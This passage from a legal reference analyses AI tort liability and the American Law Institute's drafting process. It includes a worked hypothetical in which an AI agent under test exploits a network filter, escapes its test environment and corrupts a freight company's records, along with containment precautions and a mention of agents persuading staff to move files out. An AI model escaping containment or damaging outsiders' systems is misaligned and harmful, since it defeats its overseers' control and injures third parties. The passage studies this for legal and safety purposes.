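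Open release can have the same effect. An attacker who uses a model on the developer's own servers may leave a record in the logs, but if he downloads the weights, his victims may never learn which model he used. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to prefer the riskier form of release. Negligence does too, but it also makes a jury more likely to find that choice careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that don't use independent auditors. He doubts this would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks such abilities are appearing and that developers need oversight before harm occurs.

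A text for courts could reduce the problem but not remove it. It could make the failure to test a breach in its own right and allow jurors to draw an unfavourable inference when a developer lacks records that a careful one would have kept. A company could then not improve its position by remaining ignorant. Thorough testing would still create evidence against the company, and no rule about the standard of care can change that.

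### An agent that leaves its test environment

In 2026 companies disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In a hypothetical case of this kind, a developer is measuring how well an agent finds security flaws. The test machine reaches the internet through a filter that should allow only software downloads. The agent finds a flaw in the filter, breaks into a freight company's server and corrupts its booking records. The company spends $3 million restoring them and sues the developer.

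Products liability would not help the company, because the developer had not sold or distributed the agent. In a negligence claim, the company would argue that the developer had created a foreseeable risk, which would be hard to deny after the disclosures of 2026. The developer would reply that corrupted records are a financial loss, not property damage, and courts disagree about which it is.

If the judge accepted that there was a duty, the jury would consider the precautions. Suppose that without further precautions there was a 2% chance of an escape during the tests, and an escape would cause $50 million of harm on average. The relevant loss is what the developer should have foreseen, so it can be much larger than the freight company's $3 million. The expected loss is 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. All the figures here and in the table are invented.

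| Precaution | Cost | Chance of escape afterwards | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the test machine from outside networks | $400,000 | 0.2% | $900,000 |
| Have staff watch the agent and stop it if necessary | $500,000 | 0.8% | $600,000 |
| Add staff after disconnecting the machine | $500,000 more | 0.08% | $60,000 more |

Under Hand's formula, the developer was careless to rely on the filter alone, because disconnecting the machine would have cost less than half of the loss it avoided. Using only staff would also have been careless, because disconnecting the machine would have cost less and prevented more escapes. But once the machine was disconnected, adding staff would have cost far more than it saved, so reasonable care did not require both.

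The answer changes if the agent was less likely to escape. At a 0.5% chance, disconnecting the machine would have cost $400,000 and avoided an expected loss of $225,000, so leaving it connected would have been reasonable. The cost and the expected loss are equal at a chance of just under 0.9%. The freight company would therefore look for records of earlier agents that had tried to escape. If the developer had not logged those attempts, its ignorance would help its defence, as Ramakrishnan fears.

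The burden of a precaution also includes any way it makes a test less informative. Some abilities may appear only when an agent can use the live internet. If testing the agent offline would have missed a danger that later injured the public, testing it online while staff watch could be the more careful choice.

Causation is easier to prove here than in many AI cases. Disconnecting the machine would have prevented nine in ten escapes, so it would probably have prevented this one. The malfunction doctrine would help with breach, because breaking into a stranger's server would be a crime if a person did it. The company could get its case to a jury without an expert on containment, and the developer would have to explain why it had trusted the filter.

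Suppose instead that the agent looked around the server and changed nothing, but the company spent $3 million finding that out. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar example and concludes that existing tort law offers no remedy. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over unwanted emails that had neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan's wider duty would fill this gap by borrowing from the federal computer crime statute.

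### A specimen rule in two versions

The wording below is this reference's own, not the ALI's. Both versions use "should", as Principles do. The vague version reads:

> A developer should use reasonable care to prevent an AI agent it is testing from causing physical harm to people or property outside the company.

The specific version reads:

> A developer that tests an AI agent able to break into computer systems should disconnect the test machines from outside networks. If the test needs a connection, a person able to stop the agent should watch it throughout. The developer should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. A developer that omits any of these measures has failed to use reasonable care, unless it proves that it used another measure at least as effective.

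The two would leave the freight company in different positions.

| Question | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer owe a duty although it had sold nothing? | Yes, if the records count as property | Probably, though the text does not mention outsiders' losses |
| Was it careless to rely on the filter? | The jury decides | Yes, unless the developer proves that the filter was as effective |
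| Did it need staff as well as a disconnected machine? | The jury decides | Not ordinarily |
| What if it kept no records? | The jury may take that into account | A breach, but the company must still link it to the harm |
| Are corrupted records property? | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The vague version adds little to ordinary negligence law. It would mainly stop judges from dismissing cases because the agent was still being tested. The specific version would let judges decide many cases without a jury, and developers would know in advance what to do. But under it, the developer whose agent had only a 0.5% chance of escaping would be negligent, even though that developer acted reasonably under Hand's formula. The specific version could also become obsolete, for example if agents learned to persuade employees to carry files out of a disconnected system.

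Drafters could put the vague version in the black letter and the freight company's case in an Illustration, which the ALI could replace as testing methods improved. But the freight company might then again need an expert to explain to the jury why the filter was not enough.

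## Who drafts the text, and the risk of capture

The people who help draft the ALI's text will influence whether it resembles the vague specimen rule or the specific one. Several AI developers have staff among the project's Advisers. A developer would gain from some specific rules and lose from others, which raises the risk of capture, where those whom the rules will govern control the process of making them.

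### A model of private legislatures

In *Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995), the commercial law scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott objected that scholars criticised Restatement rules without asking how the ALI's procedures shaped them. They treated the ALI as a private legislature and used a method from political science to predict its rules from what each participant wants and the procedure they follow. They applied the same method to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, whose members are chosen by state governors and which wrote the Uniform Commercial Code jointly with the ALI.

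Schwartz and Scott argue that most voting members know little about any particular project and have little reason to study a long draft outside their own fields. At the time they wrote, the annual meeting spent at most a day and a half on any subject.

The Reporters write the text and know far more than the members who vote on it. Scott argued that specialists also tend to want more change than the typical member. A member who sees a new rule therefore cannot easily tell a modest improvement from a radical one. Organised interests have the money and motive to study the draft, so they can supply the information that members lack.

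A simplified calculation, with invented figures, shows the effect. Suppose a member thinks that a precise rule on testing AI models has a 70% chance of improving the law, which she values at 1, and a 30% chance of damaging it, which she values at −3. Her expected gain is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

She votes no, even though she thinks the precise rule is probably good. A vaguer rule leaves more to judges, so it would do less good if it is right and less harm if it is wrong. If she values those outcomes at 0.3 and −0.4, her expected gain is 0.09 and she votes for it. If a group she trusts then vouches for the precise rule and her estimate of the risk falls to 10%, her expected gain from that rule rises to 0.6 and it passes. If a rival group warns her just as convincingly, her estimate returns to 30% and she votes no.

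Schwartz and Scott used formal models to predict that private legislatures will usually reject serious reform and will often adopt abstract standards that leave courts to decide. They also predicted that these bodies will adopt clear rules mainly when one interest group dominates. Those rules will usually favour that group, because a clear rule gives judges little room to undo what it won.

The Uniform Commercial Code supplied most of their evidence:

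| Who influenced the drafting | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic reformers, with little pressure from industry | The original Article 2, on sales | Broad standards |
| Banks and other secured lenders | Revisions of Articles 3, 4 and 9, on payments and secured loans | Detailed rules |
| Consumer advocates, sellers and information businesses, in conflict | The revision of Article 2 | Deadlock |

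The deadlock came after the 1995 article. Scott's *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* describes how the commissioners voted 89 to 53 in August 2001 to reject amendments that the ALI had approved three months earlier, after fourteen years of work.

### The critics and Schwartz's reply

Peter Alces and David Frisch disputed the model's assumptions. They argued that members take part in debates and read the circulated position papers, so specialists do not simply lead them. They also found no evidence that the people on drafting committees represented interests that wanted change; these people might just want better law. Mooney, in *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, largely agreed and doubted that the model could predict much.

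In *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz (2002) replied that no critic had found an error in the mathematics or offered a rival theory that predicted as well. He claimed three successful predictions: the standards in the proposed Article 2, the rules in the revised Article 9, and a Third Restatement on products liability with standards "so vacuous as to retain the status quo".

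The last claim is hard to accept. Several state high courts refused to follow section 2(b) on design defects, some because they thought it too hard on claimants, which would not have worried them if the standard were vacuous. The Restatement does fit the model in one respect, since its Reporters called section 2(b) the existing majority rule. But the model is difficult to refute if observers can classify the same section as either a standard that changed nothing or a rule that favoured manufacturers. Schwartz and Scott described their evidence as largely "anecdote and impression" and their conclusions as tentative.

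Schwartz also thought that private legislatures should return to subjects on which society already agrees on values and needs only legal expertise. AI liability is plainly not one of these. Two more recent projects better illustrate what happens when the ALI takes on a subject with organised opponents.

### The insurers' campaign

The ALI began a project on liability insurance in 2010 as a set of Principles, and recast it as a Restatement in 2014. Liability insurance pays for a customer's legal defence and damages when someone sues the customer. Feinman (2021) reports in *A User's Guide to the Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* that the project went through thirty-four drafts of various portions. The Advisers included people from Allstate, State Farm and the American Insurance Association, as well as policyholders' advocates. Members and outsiders submitted 300 formal comments from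 2014 onwards, about 80% of them from the insurers' side.

Insurers objected most strongly to the rule for interpreting policies. The Reporters wanted courts to presume that a policy's words had their plain meaning, unless outside evidence showed that a reasonable person would clearly understand them differently. Insurers argued that this would let customers escape unambiguous terms. Industry opposition delayed approval from 2017 to 2018, and the final section contained an ordinary plain meaning rule. United Policyholders' *Below the Law, Below the Belt*, written from the consumer side, concluded that the insurers' arguments had heavily influenced the text.

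The insurers nonetheless kept fighting it. Behrens and Appel (2019), in *New ALI Restatement on Liability Insurance Draws Criticism*, objected to a rule making insurers liable for malpractice by a customer's defence lawyer if they had controlled the lawyer too closely. They also objected that customers ordered to pay punitive damages could sometimes recover the money from an insurer that had wrongly refused to settle. They wrote that every court to consider that idea had rejected it. The Reporters answered that all their rules had support in the cases and that they had followed a minority of courts in only a few instances.

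This disagreement arose partly because the states' rules are hard to count. When a claimant offers to settle within the policy's limit, the insurer may prefer to risk a trial, because the customer must pay anything above the limit. Jeffrey Thomas, whose work Feinman reports, examined thirty states that address this with one or both of two rules. Thirteen require the insurer to give the customer's interests equal weight, eight require it to decide as if the policy had no limit, and nine combine the two. Equal weight is the most common rule on its own, but seventeen states use the stricter no-limit rule at least in part, so either side could claim a majority.

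After insurers and their allies lost some of the argument inside the ALI, they went to the legislatures. Six governors wrote to the ALI in protest. In 2018, Ohio's legislature declared that the Restatement was not state policy and "not an appropriate subject of notice". According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, no state had previously legislated against an entire Restatement. Arkansas, Michigan and North Dakota also passed laws against it, and Texas passed a broader law cautioning judges about Restatements in general. Tennessee instead enacted its own rules for interpreting insurance policies.

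The National Council of Insurance Legislators offered other states a milder text, the *Model Act Concerning Interpretation of State Insurance Laws* (2019, readopted in 2024). Under the act, a statement in the Restatement is not the law of a state if it conflicts with that state's constitution, statutes or precedents. That would change little, because no court should follow a Restatement against its own state's statute anyway.

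The insurers' campaign did not stop courts from using the text. Indiana's House of Representatives passed a resolution against it in 2019, but the American Law Institute's *Midwest Supreme Courts Adopt ALI Work* (2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court adopted section 26 in *Baldwin v. Standard Fire*. Section 26 protects an insurer that faces several claimants and pays its whole policy limit into court for them to divide. The first party to benefit from the text in Indiana was an insurer that had done this with its $100,000 limit.

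The model accounts for some of this. Two organised sides competed, approval came late, and the ALI kept to familiar law on the most disputed point. The model is less able to explain why members approved fifty sections, including some that insurers considered radical. Behrens and Appel blame the members' ignorance of insurance law, but Schwartz and Scott predict that members who cannot judge a reform will reject it. Here, many members apparently trusted the Reporters.

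### Consumer contracts, attacked from both sides

The Restatement of Consumer Contracts, which members approved in 2022, covers standard terms people accept when they buy something or open an account. Its drafters made it fairly easy for a business to bind customers to terms they had not read, and in exchange gave courts power to strike out unfair terms.

The Reporters, three law professors, tried to determine what courts were doing by collecting large sets of decisions and counting the outcomes. Gregory Klass of Georgetown re-examined the cases on whether a company's privacy policy is a contract and did not find the clear trend the Reporters had described. Adam Levitin, Nancy Kim, Lauren Willis and five colleagues reviewed cases behind several sections and concluded that many were irrelevant or did not support the rule. The Reporters defended their work. Their method had at least allowed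 outsiders to repeat the count, which would have been hard to do with Prosser's list for section 402A.

Consumer advocates and more than twenty state attorneys general thought the draft would weaken customers' protection against terms that nobody reads. Business groups thought it would strengthen that protection. Fund (2021), in *When Lawyers No Longer Interpret the Law but Create It*, complained that courts would gain almost unlimited discretion to refuse to enforce consumer contracts, and blamed "a minority of legal activists" with too much influence in the ALI. Joyce, president of the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), a business-backed group that campaigns for limits on liability, urged ALI members to vote against the text in *ALI Oversteps With Expansive Restatement Of Contract Law*. ATRA's *New ATRA Report American Law Institute Pushes Advocacy Instead of Education* (2022) announced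 plans to send its criticisms to every state and federal judge.

The association had done something similar before. It disliked an earlier ALI rule on the care landowners owe trespassers, and reported persuading 24 states since 2011 to write the older law into statute (American Tort Reform Association, 2020). Schwartz and Scott's model ends when the members vote, but a group that expects to win in the legislatures has less reason to compromise with the Reporters.

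Complaints from both sides do not prove that a text is balanced. An interest group may attack a draft that already favours it, hoping to get more. The dispute does, however, support Alces and Frisch on one point. The most damaging criticism came from scholars who had read the cases, several of them ALI members, so at least some of the membership was well informed.

That kind of check will be harder for the AI project. Because the ALI is writing Principles, a sceptical professor will have no count of states to redo. Many of the important facts, such as how often an agent escapes from a test or what it costs to prevent this, are in the developers' files.

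### The AI project's Advisers

The American Law Institute publishes the names of everyone taking part in its AI project. By early December 2026 the list contained the two Reporters, 49 Advisers and about 270 people in the Members Consultative Group. The Advisers include Priya Aiyar of Warner Bros. Discovery and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Sandy Steel appointed as an Adviser to the American Law Institute* confirms Steel's appointment.

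| Listed employer | Advisers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | Catherine Sharkey (New York University), Bryan Choi (Colorado), Chinmayi Sharma (Fordham) |
| Courts, including retired judges | 8 | Kevin Newsom (a federal appeals court), Monica Márquez (Colorado Supreme Court) |
| Law firms | 8 | Justin Nelson (Susman Godfrey), Neal Katyal (Milbank) |
| AI and technology companies | 8 | Two each from Anthropic and Google; one each from OpenAI, xAI, Apple and Salesforce |
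| Other businesses | 5 | Laura Stein (Mondelez), Philip Dawson (Armilla AI) |
| Non-profit organisations | 3 | James Anderson (RAND), Marc Rotenberg (Center for AI and Digital Policy) |

Staff of AI and technology companies make up 16% of the Advisers. Counting only companies that train leading general-purpose models (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), the share is 12%. At least three of the law-firm Advisers have mainly represented claimants or led major suits against AI companies. Nelson represented authors in their copyright suit against Anthropic, and he now advises on the same draft as two Anthropic employees.

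The balance of affiliations shifted during 2026 without any new appointment. At the end of July, the American Law Institute still listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. By December it listed him at Anthropic, raising technology companies' representation from seven to eight. Harold Kim's listed employer changed from the US Chamber of Commerce, whose legal reform arm had attacked the insurance text, to the accounting firm KPMG. The consultative group grew by about forty people over the same four months.

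Both changes show why a single count is a poor measure of influence. Cuéllar had the same expertise in July as in December, and the ALI may have chosen him for his experience as a judge.

For comparison, the ALI's project on medical malpractice had 54 Advisers, and its roster lists only two as employees of a hospital system or a malpractice insurer. At least six were lawyers who represent injured people. Doctors and hospitals also had defence lawyers among the Advisers, and two medical associations had their own representatives on the project. Even so, the companies whose care will be judged under the AI text have a larger direct presence in that project than hospitals and insurers had in the malpractice one.

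Some of the difference is justified. A law professor can find hundreds of independent surgeons to explain surgery, but few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. Drafters who excluded the companies' staff might require ineffective tests or overlook effective ones.

Relying on Advisers from developers carries its own risk, regardless of how anyone votes. In the hypothetical case of the escaped agent, disconnecting the test machine would have cost $400,000 and avoided $900,000 of expected loss, so leaving it connected was careless. Suppose an Adviser from a developer sincerely told the Reporters that disconnecting such machines usually costs $1 million because the tests take longer. The precaution would then cost more than the loss it avoids, and the Reporters might drop it from the draft. Perhaps nobody else at the meeting would know enough to object.

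Companies also help inform the wider membership. Andy Song, a Google DeepMind lawyer and one of the Advisers, gave members an overview of AI at their 2025 annual meeting, according to the American Law Institute. Nothing suggests the talk was slanted, but Schwartz and Scott assumed this situation, in which members depend on an interested party to explain a subject they do not know.

The consultative group is more varied. It includes lawyers from Amazon, Google and Johnson & Johnson, but also from the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and several large claimants' firms. Christopher Appel, who co-wrote the 2019 attack on the insurance Restatement, is a member, as is Tom Baker, its Reporter. Other members include Kim and Willis, who checked the consumer contracts cases, and Gregory Keating, who accused the Third Restatement's Reporters of taking sides. Between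 July and December the ALI added Laura Foggan, an insurers' lawyer whose *Concerns Mount Concerning the American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law* (2018) criticised the insurance project. She is listed separately from the Advisers and the consultative group, so she is probably a liaison for an outside body. With so many experienced opponents involved, one side is unlikely to prevail unnoticed. On Schwartz and Scott's theory, a vague text that adds little to ordinary negligence is more likely.

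### Leaving clients at the door

The ALI's main safeguard is Council Rule 4.03, which expects members to "leave client interests at the door" and to speak, write and vote on their own convictions. The ALI Adviser's *Leaving Clients at the Door* reprints the rule, and in it Stephanie Middleton, the ALI's deputy director, explains that members may still draw on what they have learned from representing clients. The distinction is sensible, but a lawyer who has defended manufacturers for twenty years may sincerely hold views that favor them.

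The American Law Institute's *Policy Statement and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest* (2020) sets more detailed rules for Reporters. A prospective Reporter must give the Director a memorandum on past, current and planned work that might cause a conflict, and must update it during the project. If the conflict is serious, the Reporter should turn down the outside work, withdraw from it, or leave the issue to a co-Reporter. Reporters should also tell the Council and the annual meeting about relevant engagements. They may not use an Illustration that parallels the facts of a case they are working on until the case is over. The ALI doesn't forbid outside work altogether, because it pays Reporters too little to justify such a ban.

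Advisers and consultative group members have lighter duties. They should be objective, watch for conflicts, and follow the American Bar Association's rule on lawyers who take part in law reform. Under that rule, a lawyer who knows that a decision may materially benefit a client must disclose that fact but "need not identify the client".

These rules make AI company employees the easiest participants to assess, because the roster names their employer. An outside lawyer who advises OpenAI or sues it may have just as strong an interest, but colleagues might learn only that some client stands to gain. The count of eight company employees therefore understates how many Advisers on both sides have a professional stake.

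The procedures for Reporters focus more on engagements such as legal advice and expert testimony than on shareholdings. The American Law Institute's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2009) tells officers and Council members not to advance their economic interests through a project, but its detailed ownership rules cover only companies that do business with the ALI. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so more of the project's participants may soon own shares in a developer. Requiring Advisers to disclose such holdings would take little effort and would remove an obvious reason for suspicion.

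### Choosing the Reporter

The choice of Reporter, made before any Adviser is appointed, may be the most important one. The Reporter writes the first draft, so this choice can settle the text's general direction. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski published a proposed revision of section 402A in 1992, the year the ALI appointed them to restate products liability. Readers of that proposal could have guessed that they would favour a test based on risks and benefits.

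The AI Reporters' views were also partly known. According to the ALI's website, Mark Geistfeld had worked on liability for self-driving vehicle crashes for about a decade. Ketan Ramakrishnan had argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and had co-written a primer on AI tort liability for RAND that year. While drafting, both have expressed scepticism about broad strict liability in published articles on the subject.

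Several Advisers would take a different approach: Sharkey favours products liability, Choi the customary care of the field, and Sharma licensing. Gabriel Weil, a leading advocate of strict liability for the most dangerous AI, is not on the roster. Keating, who defends strict liability for defective products, is only in the consultative group. Advocates of strict liability could fairly complain that they have less access to the drafting than supporters of a negligence standard.

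That complaint is about the range of opinion, not capture. A Reporter needs expertise, and few people become experts without forming opinions. There is no evidence that either Reporter adopted his views to please a developer, and some of those views would be expensive for developers. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's bad behaviour alone, and would hold developers liable for financial losses that their agents cause by fraud.

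### What would count as evidence

Neither company lawyers among the Advisers nor a text based on negligence would show capture. Both Reporters and many independent scholars already preferred some form of negligence, so the text could adopt it without pressure from companies. A change after an industry objection is also weak evidence by itself. For example, insurers got their plain meaning rule, but they may have been right that courts generally read policies that way.

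A stronger sign of capture would be a rule that helped developers, had little support in the cases and appeared in neither Reporter's earlier work. For example, the ALI could recommend treating an ISO certificate for AI management as conclusive proof of reasonable care. That would reverse the usual rule that complying with a standard is only evidence of reasonable care, and neither Reporter has argued for it. If the recommendation entered the draft after developers commented, and the Reporters' Notes gave no good reason for it, capture would be the most likely explanation. Suspicion would be greater if the text stated developers' protections precisely and their duties vaguely. The same test applies to capture by claimants' lawyers. A late draft might, for instance, presume that a model caused the harm whenever its logs were missing, without any authority for so broad a presumption.

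Outsiders will struggle to apply this test. Only participants and ALI members can see the early drafts and the comments on the project, and the ALI no longer transcribes discussions among the Advisers and in the Council. For the insurance project, the Reporters prepared nineteen documents comparing successive drafts, which gave members a fairly complete record of what changed. If the ALI published the same kind of record for the AI text, along with the comments, anyone could check whether the changes followed the better arguments or those with more funding behind them. For now, the public can request the Reporters' disclosure memoranda, although the ALI may redact them.

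## Speed, legislation and competing sources of rules

The ALI's liability insurance project went through thirty-four drafts, but it did not take unusually long.

| Project | Started | Members' final approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Corporate Governance | 1978 | 1992 | 14 |
| Restatement on products liability | 1991 | 1997 | 6 |
| Principles on software contracts | 2004 | 2009 | 5 |
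| Restatement on liability insurance | 2010 | 2018 | 8 |
| Restatement of Consumer Contracts | 2012 | 2022 | 10 |

Publication can take another year or more, as it did for the products liability text of 1998. The members will finish the AI project in about 2029 if it matches the fastest of these projects, or in 2038 if it matches the slowest. Courts could cite approved parts earlier, though probably not before May 2027.

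AI changes much faster. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) estimated that an expensive ability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, and that developers update their models almost weekly. In September 2024, a month before the ALI's Council approved the project, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. An agent escaping from a test was then mostly a theoretical worry, but by late 2026 companies had disclosed real escapes. The Reporters have already had to rebuild their first chapter around AI models and systems instead of algorithms.

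### What would go out of date

Named techniques would age first, such as the specimen rule's instruction to disconnect test machines.

Numerical thresholds also become outdated. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California and Illinois use the same two in their AI safety laws: 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and $500 million in revenue for the developer. Ball puts gains in efficiency at around 400% a year. If this means that a developer needs a quarter as much computation each year to reach the same ability, then after three years it would need 1/64 of the original amount, or about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and a model as capable as those the legislators had in mind would fall outside the law. Ball adds that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would not have covered them, because those models owe much of their ability to training after the initial run.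 California's law, which came a year after the first such model, counts that training too.

Rules on who owes a duty to whom should last longer than rules about technical practice, because whether a developer must take care to protect a stranger does not depend on how it trains its models. Courts still apply Section 402A, which dates from 1965, though most of the products sold then are gone.

Even these rules can rest on assumptions that stop being true. Most courts judge a product's design as of the time of sale, and MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm's note, observes that products liability is a poor fit for systems that keep changing after deployment. Suppose the agent in the lift case had spent six months learning from the warehouse's own records before it passed the worn cable. A rule that shifted responsibility to the operator at release would make the operator answer for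 habits that the developer's training method had produced. Ball thinks that continual learning could outdate the idea of a single, fixed model, and he would regulate companies instead of models. An ALI text could take a similar approach by placing duties on whoever controls the system's further training.

### Would an early text freeze the law?

Common law rules improve as judges see more cases. Ball doubts that tort law suits the development of advanced models, but he accepts that it adapts to harms as they occur, while legislators would have to guess at them. If the ALI recommended rules on the strength of a few preliminary rulings, courts might adopt its wording before they had learned much. Balganesh's example of Pennsylvania landlords shows how long adopted wording can last. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball describes the Third Restatement on products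 liability as "often effectively treated as statute". This description is too strong for section 2(b), which several high courts rejected, but it fairly describes what can happen after a court adopts a section.

But waiting helps only if courts decide cases, and Ball himself notes that most tort suits are dismissed or settled and leave no precedent. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, the month the ALI's project began, and settled before the Reporters circulated their second draft. Fathom adds that the field will have changed so much by the time a case reaches a courtroom that companies will probably learn little from the outcome about what reasonable care then requires of them.

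Defenders of an early text can also reply that courts may cite drafts while the ALI can still revise them. The history of section 2(b) only partly supports this reply, because Connecticut's Supreme Court declined to adopt the section even after the final Comments had met the court's objection to a draft. Oregon's Supreme Court, by contrast, adopted a rule from the Principles of Corporate Governance in 1985, seven years before the ALI finished them, and so risked relying on a rule that the ALI might change. Drafters can learn from early citations what judges object to, but the ALI cannot revise a decision that relied on a draft.

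The ALI also rarely revises a finished Restatement between editions. Section 402A stood for 33 years before the ALI replaced it. For the Uniform Commercial Code, the ALI and the uniform law commissioners maintain a permanent editorial board, which issues new commentary as problems arise. A similar board for AI could replace outdated Illustrations without reopening the black-letter rules.

The objection that a restatement would freeze the law is therefore strong against a text that prescribes particular tests, but weaker against a rule on who owes a duty, because a state's high court will have to decide that in its first AI case anyway. Its decision will bind the lower courts whether or not the American Law Institute has written anything. Without an expert text, the court would work from the facts of one dispute and the arguments of two parties.

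### What legislatures have done

State legislatures have moved faster than the ALI. In the two years it took the Reporters to produce two preliminary drafts, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on the most advanced models. Congress has considered several bills, and the European Union has rewritten its law on defective products.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Can an injured person sue under it? | What it leaves for an expert text |
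|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, though it does not expressly rule out private suits | The care owed in ordinary accidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | No | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | The same, and the weight of its audits |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Not enacted | Yes | The meaning of reasonable care |
| Senate draft on advanced models | No published text | Not settled | Ordinary accidents, if state tort law survives |
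| EU Product Liability Directive | National rules due by 9 December 2026 | Yes, without proving carelessness | The safety people may expect; losses to businesses |

The California, New York and Illinois laws concentrate on the most severe harms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois added annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits, but California's does not, so a claimant there could argue that breaking the law is evidence of carelessness.

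That argument would not help the visitor in the lift case, because California's law covers catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, and the visitor broke a leg. The argument would be much stronger if a developer had promised in its framework to disconnect its test machines but left one connected, and an escaped agent then caused a disaster.

Some states tie legal protection to technical standards. Under Texas's AI statute, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence against the attorney general if it substantially follows NIST's supplement on generative AI or a similar framework. The defence does not extend to injury suits. Ohio's 2018 data breach law goes further and provides a defence to tort suits if the company's security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Companies have a year to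 catch up whenever the framework changes, which keeps the statute current without new legislation. The ALI could likewise refer to the latest version of a standard, but only as evidence of care.

### Federal law and preemption

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. MoFo Tech reports that in late 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws through a task force. The order does not preempt any state law by itself, because the department must first persuade a court that the Constitution or a federal statute preempts that law.

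In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

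The wording of a federal statute can decide whether an injured person can sue under state common law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller had killed a woman, and her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. A federal statute barred states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat equipment. The US Supreme Court held that this phrase did not cover common law claims, so the suit could continue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst during a man's heart procedure, and the statute barred state "requirements" for medical devices that differed from federal ones. The Court held that common law duties were requirements, so the claim failed.

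Ordinary negligence law would probably survive under the House draft's wording, because it applies to everyone and does not target AI. An ALI section on how developers should test their models would be easier to challenge as preempted, since a state court that adopted it would be making a rule about AI development. A more specific text would therefore help judges more but be more likely to be preempted. Congress could remove the doubt with a clause preserving tort claims, as it has in other safety statutes.

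Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a federal duty of care requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. If it let injured people sue, judges would have to decide what the duty requires, and they might turn to an expert text. If only the government could enforce the duty, its officials would decide instead.

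The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do more for injured people by treating AI systems as products and giving victims a federal claim against developers. The Act would settle a question the ALI's third chapter addresses, but courts would still have to decide what reasonable care in design involves. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any that remain pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

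### Europe's stricter rule

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. If the lift had fallen in Germany, the visitor could sue the company that made the maintenance agent, and perhaps the developer of the underlying model as the maker of a defective component. If a defendant defied a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court would presume the product was defective. That would reduce the advantage American developers gain from holding the records.

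The directive contains no standard of care that an expert text could define. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and national judges will have to decide what safety people are entitled to expect of an AI agent. Experts in Europe tried to influence the legislation itself. The European Law Institute, which European lawyers founded in 2011 partly on the ALI's model, published its own draft of a revised directive in 2022.

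The directive compensates only individuals, so the freight company whose booking records the escaped agent corrupted would have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but abandoned it in 2025. European courts therefore still lack a common account of what a careful developer does.

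### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball's main alternative to judge-made standards is a market in private regulators. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. The certificate would give it a safe harbour (protection from liability for those who meet a stated standard) against tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its model. This protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

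Ball argues that juries and judges without technical training would otherwise write the first standards for AI, in whatever order accident cases reached them, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. He also compares AI to the telephone network, because victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot, because the developer's model composes the words, whereas a phone company carries words composed by its customers.

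Under the safe harbour, the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting would probably lose unless she could prove gross negligence. The visitor could still sue, because nobody misused the maintenance agent. So could the freight company, since Ball would preserve liability when a developer's own internal model escapes and injures outsiders.

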